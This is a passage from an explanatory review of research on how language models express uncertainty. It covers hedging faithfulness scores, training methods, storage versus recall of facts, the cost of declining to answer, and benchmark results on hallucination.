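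| Be only as specific as your knowledge allows | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if you are uncertain | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if you are uncertain, with four examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the plain instruction, the models never hedged, although they often gave contradictory answers when asked again. Asking for hedges produced some, but they were often misplaced. The best score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and it fell to 0.53 when the instruction included examples. Hedging every answer at 50% would score higher than either. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak relationship, which is more direct evidence of poor hedging than the scores.

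All five models are now long out of date. The experiment matters mainly because later researchers adopted its definitions.

### Attempts to improve hedging

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics and science questions. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best simple instruction for each model and dataset raised the range to 0.50–0.62.

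The paper's own method uses a longer instruction, which another language model writes. It describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues also tried the examples without the description. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Simple instruction | Hedge examples only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
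| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The description helped every model, but at least about half of each gain came from the examples alone. No score in the table is above 0.75, so the models may just have hedged more often. Human annotators preferred the method's answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time. This suggests the method is useful, but it doesn't show whether the hedges matched the models' confidence.

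An outside team from Amsterdam and Portugal got higher scores by changing the model itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and calculated how often the other samples contradicted each answer. They then added a phrase to each answer to match the model's confidence in it, from "certain" down to "impossible", and trained the model on the results. The procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only teaches the model to describe its own consistency.

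The more successful version of the training raised cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters), from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 (7 billion) and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 (13 billion). The larger OLMo 2 model scored almost as well on two datasets it had not trained on, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Its hedges varied widely, so uniform hedging cannot explain the improvement.

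The wording is less convincing. On PopQA, 54% of this model's answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Readers would take that as a denial, but the model gives a different name each time it is asked, so "I don't know" would be more useful.

### Hedges across different tasks

A model could use hedges consistently even if it used them differently from people. If it always used "perhaps" for answers with a confidence of 0.8, regular users could learn what the word meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yona was not involved, but Liu and Cohan had both worked with Yona on *MetaFaith*, so the study is not fully independent.

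For each model and task, they calculated the model's average confidence when it used each hedge, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence on new questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had similar average confidence, so learning their meanings would tell a user little.

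Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, whether the model hedged was more informative than which words it used. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged statements, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen.

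Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are harder to assess. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of each step with the model's confidence in that step. *MetaFaith*-style instructions, which had helped ordinary models, made almost no difference to average faithfulness. The team, also from Yale, includes Liu and Cohan but not Yona.

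Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, this training reduced the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated from its internal states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The model's answers contained more hesitation and self-correction, although the model had not become less confident. Qwen2.5-7B changed in a similar way.

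These were small open models, and the evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models.

### How reliable are the measurements?

A language model usually scores decisiveness, because people can't read every answer. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra for this in 2024 and found that its scores generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret hedges. Liu and colleagues later tested the same scoring set-up on 300 hedged answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings. Their replacement reached 0.67, and the one that Gani and colleagues used in 2026 reached 0.88 on short answers.

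The weak judge casts doubt on small differences in the 2024 results, such as 0.70 for one model against 0.63 for another. It hardly affects the main finding, because the answers to the plain instruction contained no hedges for it to misjudge.

People can read the same hedge differently, but even a good judge gives it a single number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead represents a hedge as a spread of probabilities that readers might plausibly take from it in context.

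Confidence is harder to measure than decisiveness, because there is no human rating to check it against. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways for the same reasoning texts:

| Source of the confidence estimate | Faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1-8B | Faithfulness of QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal states | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| The probabilities of the words it generated | 0.78 | 0.76 |
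| Repeated sampling from each step | 0.66 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B does better under the first two methods, and QwQ-32B does slightly better under the third. Across whole texts, the correlation between wording and confidence was 0.63 when confidence was measured with word probabilities, but only 0.10 with repeated sampling, the method closest to Yona's. Researchers who claim that a model hedges faithfully therefore need to say how they measured its confidence.

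The scores in this table are not comparable with the earlier ones. Some of cMFG's ten bins can be nearly empty, which makes the score unstable, so Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence a model uses. Under this version, a model whose confidence ranges evenly from 0.6 to 1 would score 0.8 without ever hedging.

### Consistent but wrong

A model can give the same false answer every time. Its intrinsic confidence is then high, so it gets a full score for faithfulness when it states that answer without hedging. Eikema and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since a faithful answer can still mislead.

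Yona replies that faithful uncertainty concerns the model's own state, not the truth of its answers. Yona and colleagues gave two arguments for this in 2024, the first of which is practical. The usual goal is calibration, but a model that can't distinguish its true answers from its false ones can achieve it only by hedging them all equally, which is useless. Such a model could still, in principle, report its own consistency.

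The second argument is that calibration can conflict with honesty. Suppose a model has learned a false claim from conspiracy forums and repeats it every time it is asked. A calibrated model would have to add "I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent its own confidence.

The 2026 paper adds that users should be able to take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Yona and colleagues call the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct.

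The practical argument is the stronger of the two. Most users want to know whether an answer is right, and someone who acts on a conspiracy theory gains little from knowing that the model repeats it consistently. Faithful hedges help these users only as far as consistent answers are more often correct. In the 2024 experiment, more accurate models generally had higher confidence. But this result compares different models, and users need to know which of a single model's answers to trust.

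## Knowing what the model knows: current research

A language model can get a fact wrong either because it never learned the fact or because it learned it but fails to produce it when asked. Much of Yona's recent work is about distinguishing these cases and determining how far a model can recognise when its own answer is doubtful.

In 2024 Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples after the main training. They found that models learned new facts slowly this way and hallucinated more once they had learned them. This makes it more important to know which facts a model has already stored.

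### Facts that models store but fail to recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), with Yona as last author, examined this using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the paper's examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The team tests whether a model has stored a fact by showing it the passage leading up to the answer, then having it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The team counts the fact as stored if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of the two tasks.

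To test recall, the team asks four questions without the passage. Two ask, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig. The other two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it is right more than half the time on all four. The team runs the test with and without written working, which the paper calls "thinking".

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34%. With thinking, the figure fell to 11–12%. Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, although Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of them:

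| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Increasing a model's size mainly helps it store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of missing facts fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up more of the remaining errors. Developers usually respond to factual errors with a bigger model or more data, but "if the facts are already encoded, neither helps", Calderon told Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*.

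Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test. It would pass at least one of the two storage tests for 99% of facts, but all four recall tests for only 66%. That difference is about the size of the reported gap, even though the tests in this example are equally hard. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the definitions' true effect is smaller. GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of its stored facts when only the direct questions counted, which suggests that a real recall problem remains.

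The effects of thinking support the distinction better. In models built for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. Thinking also made answers more consistently correct, which rules out lucky hits among more varied answers as the main cause. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find a fact it already holds, since none of the questions needs several steps of reasoning. Some of the recovered answers could still be inferences from related facts.

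### The cost of declining to answer

Yona told VentureBeat in June 2026 that there are "broadly two ways to improve" the factuality of large language models, as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Google paper tackles LLM hallucinations with "faithful uncertainty"*. In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues describe these as teaching a model more facts and making it better at recognising which facts it lacks. They argue that most progress on simple factual questions has come from the first, and that the second may be fundamentally difficult.

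The difficulty is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 2025 study of weighted voting showed that good calibration does not guarantee it. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

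To show what this means in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right:

1. They drew scores for right answers from a distribution that leans towards high confidence, Beta(1.8, 1.0), and for wrong answers from one that leans low, Beta(1.0, 1.3). The two overlap heavily and give an AUROC of 0.71.
2. They adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration could not explain the result.
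3. They had the model decline every question whose score fell below a threshold, and raised the threshold until errors fell to the target.

Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers, or 39 of every 75. The paper calls this loss the "utility tax". Its 5% refers to all questions asked, including those the model declines. Among the answers the model still gives, about 12% are wrong. The last row below, calculated from the same two distributions, shows a stricter target:

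| Policy, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Errors on 5% of all questions | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| Errors in 5% of the answers given | 2 | 0.1 | 98 |

Meeting the paper's 5% target means giving up about 28% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, but less than 5% at 0.95 or above. The argument therefore depends on whether current models are still in the range that Yona and colleagues found. Some of their evidence is old, since two of the three studies they describe in detail used GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

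They also cite mathematical proofs that some hallucination is inevitable. One, by Kalai and Vempala, shows that a calibrated model must sometimes generate false statements about facts it cannot infer from others. But a model can always avoid errors if it is allowed to decline to answer, so the practical dispute is over how much usefulness it would lose by doing so.

For evidence on leading models, Yona and colleagues use SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 benchmark of short factual questions that Yona co-wrote with Lukas Haas and others. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. Those that made fewer errors declined many questions and gave fewer right answers. No model came close to combining few errors with many right answers, and Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are poor at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

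### What newer models show

Results from late 2026 are more encouraging. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, currently has 3,000 questions and gives models no access to tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By October 2026 the top score was 54, on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

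Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right, including refusals. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The table converts the published figures into approximate results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
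|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

The trade-off is still visible, because the models with the most right answers also have the most wrong ones. But Carbon gives about 12 fewer wrong answers than Opus and only about 7 fewer right ones. If Carbon could have matched Fable's 68 right answers by attempting every question, then it lost 10 of those 68, or about 15%, by declining enough questions to get errors down to 5% of all questions. The simulated model lost 52% of its right answers to reach the same target. Carbon's true loss could be higher or lower, since the scores don't show how many right answers it withheld.

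The results also qualify the claim that progress comes mainly from more knowledge. On the test's previous version, Argon got 5 percentage points fewer questions right than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of its improvement on a broader index to fewer hallucinations. Argon may have hallucinated less simply because it was more willing to decline to answer. That explanation fits Carbon less well, because Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon while the hallucination rate rose only from 4% to 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It is still unclear how much of Carbon's gain came from extra knowledge and how much from better distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

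Yona and colleagues propose publishing the full curve of right answers against errors for every threshold, because readers can't tell from a single result whether a model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or only declines to answer more often.

### Do the two 2026 papers agree?

The position paper attributes most past gains to storing more facts, and the Gemma results in *Empty Shelves* are consistent with this. Calderon and colleagues disagree with the position paper mainly about future gains, which should come from better recall if leading models have already stored nearly everything in the test. That conclusion is safest for facts like those in the test, which all appear in Wikipedia. A model may not have stored a company's internal records or an obscure local event at all.

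*Empty Shelves* also makes the boundary of a model's knowledge less clear. On a slide from the 2025 talk, Yona divided questions into those a model could answer and those it would get wrong if forced, and described the division as "mostly determined in pre-training". In the later study, leading models could access 10–20% of the facts only with thinking, so whether they can answer questions about those facts depends on how much computation they use.

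A model that thinks for longer may recover more facts but also answer more often when it has no fact to recover. In *Empty Shelves*, thinking greatly improved recall. The position paper cites several studies in which thinking increased hallucinations and made models worse at declining questions they could not answer. These findings can both be true, because *Empty Shelves* leaves refusals out of its scores and measures whether the right answer appears. A study would need to count both effects on the same questions to find out whether the gain in recall outweighs the increase in unfounded answers.

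### Hedging and searching

Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a model can hedge when it is unsure instead of declining to answer. If a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 of them are right, declining to give any of them loses 60 right answers, while stating them all flatly gives users 40 errors without warning. Hedging gives users all 100 answers along with a reason to check them.

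This gives users more information but does not remove the 40 errors. Under the new definition, a developer could report far fewer hallucinations after changing only the wording. Yona and colleagues guard against this by requiring that hedges match the model's confidence, but anyone comparing models would still need the ordinary error rate. The model would also still make confident errors. AA-Omniscience cannot be used to test the proposal because its published categories do not separate hedged answers from unhedged ones.

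Metacognition is also useful in agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a search engine. Yona and colleagues argue that a model that can look things up has more need to know what it doesn't know than one that can't, because it must decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds. They cite studies in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary. Ordinary benchmarks don't detect this overuse because they grade only the final answer.

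A simple rule shows what the decision requires. If $p$ is the probability that the model's own answer is right, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of a search that would correct it, the model should search when

$$(1-p)L > c.$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as a search, the model should search whenever $p$, the chance that its answer is right, is below 95%. Intrinsic confidence is no substitute for $p$, because a model that repeats the same false claim every time would have high confidence and would not search. It might even reject a correct source because it contradicts that claim. Faithful uncertainty can therefore prevent many needless searches, but it protects less well against the errors that a search would be most useful for catching.

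### Objections and replies

Users may prefer decisive answers, and constant hedging can make a model look incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal does not cover creative writing, and that in a long answer the model can flag a single date or line of code without qualifying everything else. This addresses the objection, but users also have to understand the warning. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, reports an experiment in which 5,151 people judged AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Indicators of the AI's confidence changed their first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. The study also included interviews and a survey, which found that people interpret AI confidence in many different ways. Few are likely to guess the position paper's intended meaning of "I am confident", which is that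 the model would give the same answer again.

Another objection is that models already contain the information needed to separate truth from error, and that researchers only need better probes, which are small programs that read this information from a model's internal activity. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single signal marks truth across all the obscure facts a model might encounter. They note that existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions, and that when Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to deliberate safety violations, the training did not carry over to hallucinations.

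*Empty Shelves* gives the objection some support. Models that struggled to answer reverse questions could pick the right answer from a list about as well as they could for direct questions, so they had usable information that their own answers did not show. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than rejecting a wrong answer with nothing to compare it to, but the result suggests that discrimination could improve.

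Researchers can also look beyond the consistency of one model's answers. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a score that adds an estimate of how far the model is from an ideal one. The score's developers say it can flag confident errors that a consistency check might miss. Such a score could help an agent decide when to search, even if the model cannot explain its uncertainty.

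The position paper also acknowledges that a model may learn to sound uncertain without relying on information about its own state. For example, it could hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name. One check is to train a second model to predict the first one's confidence. If the second does as well as the first, the test gives no evidence that the first has special access to its own state.

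In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The predictions tracked actual accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the rest. The models learned to track consistency early, and this ability carried over to new datasets, while the ability to track accuracy came later and did not carry over.

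This supports the position paper by showing that models can learn to report their own consistency across subjects, as faithful uncertainty requires, and that a general ability to detect their own errors is much harder to teach. It also makes the proposal's weakness more serious. Yax and colleagues warn that calibration training may not teach models to recognise their confident errors, which Yona's definition still counts as hallucinations.
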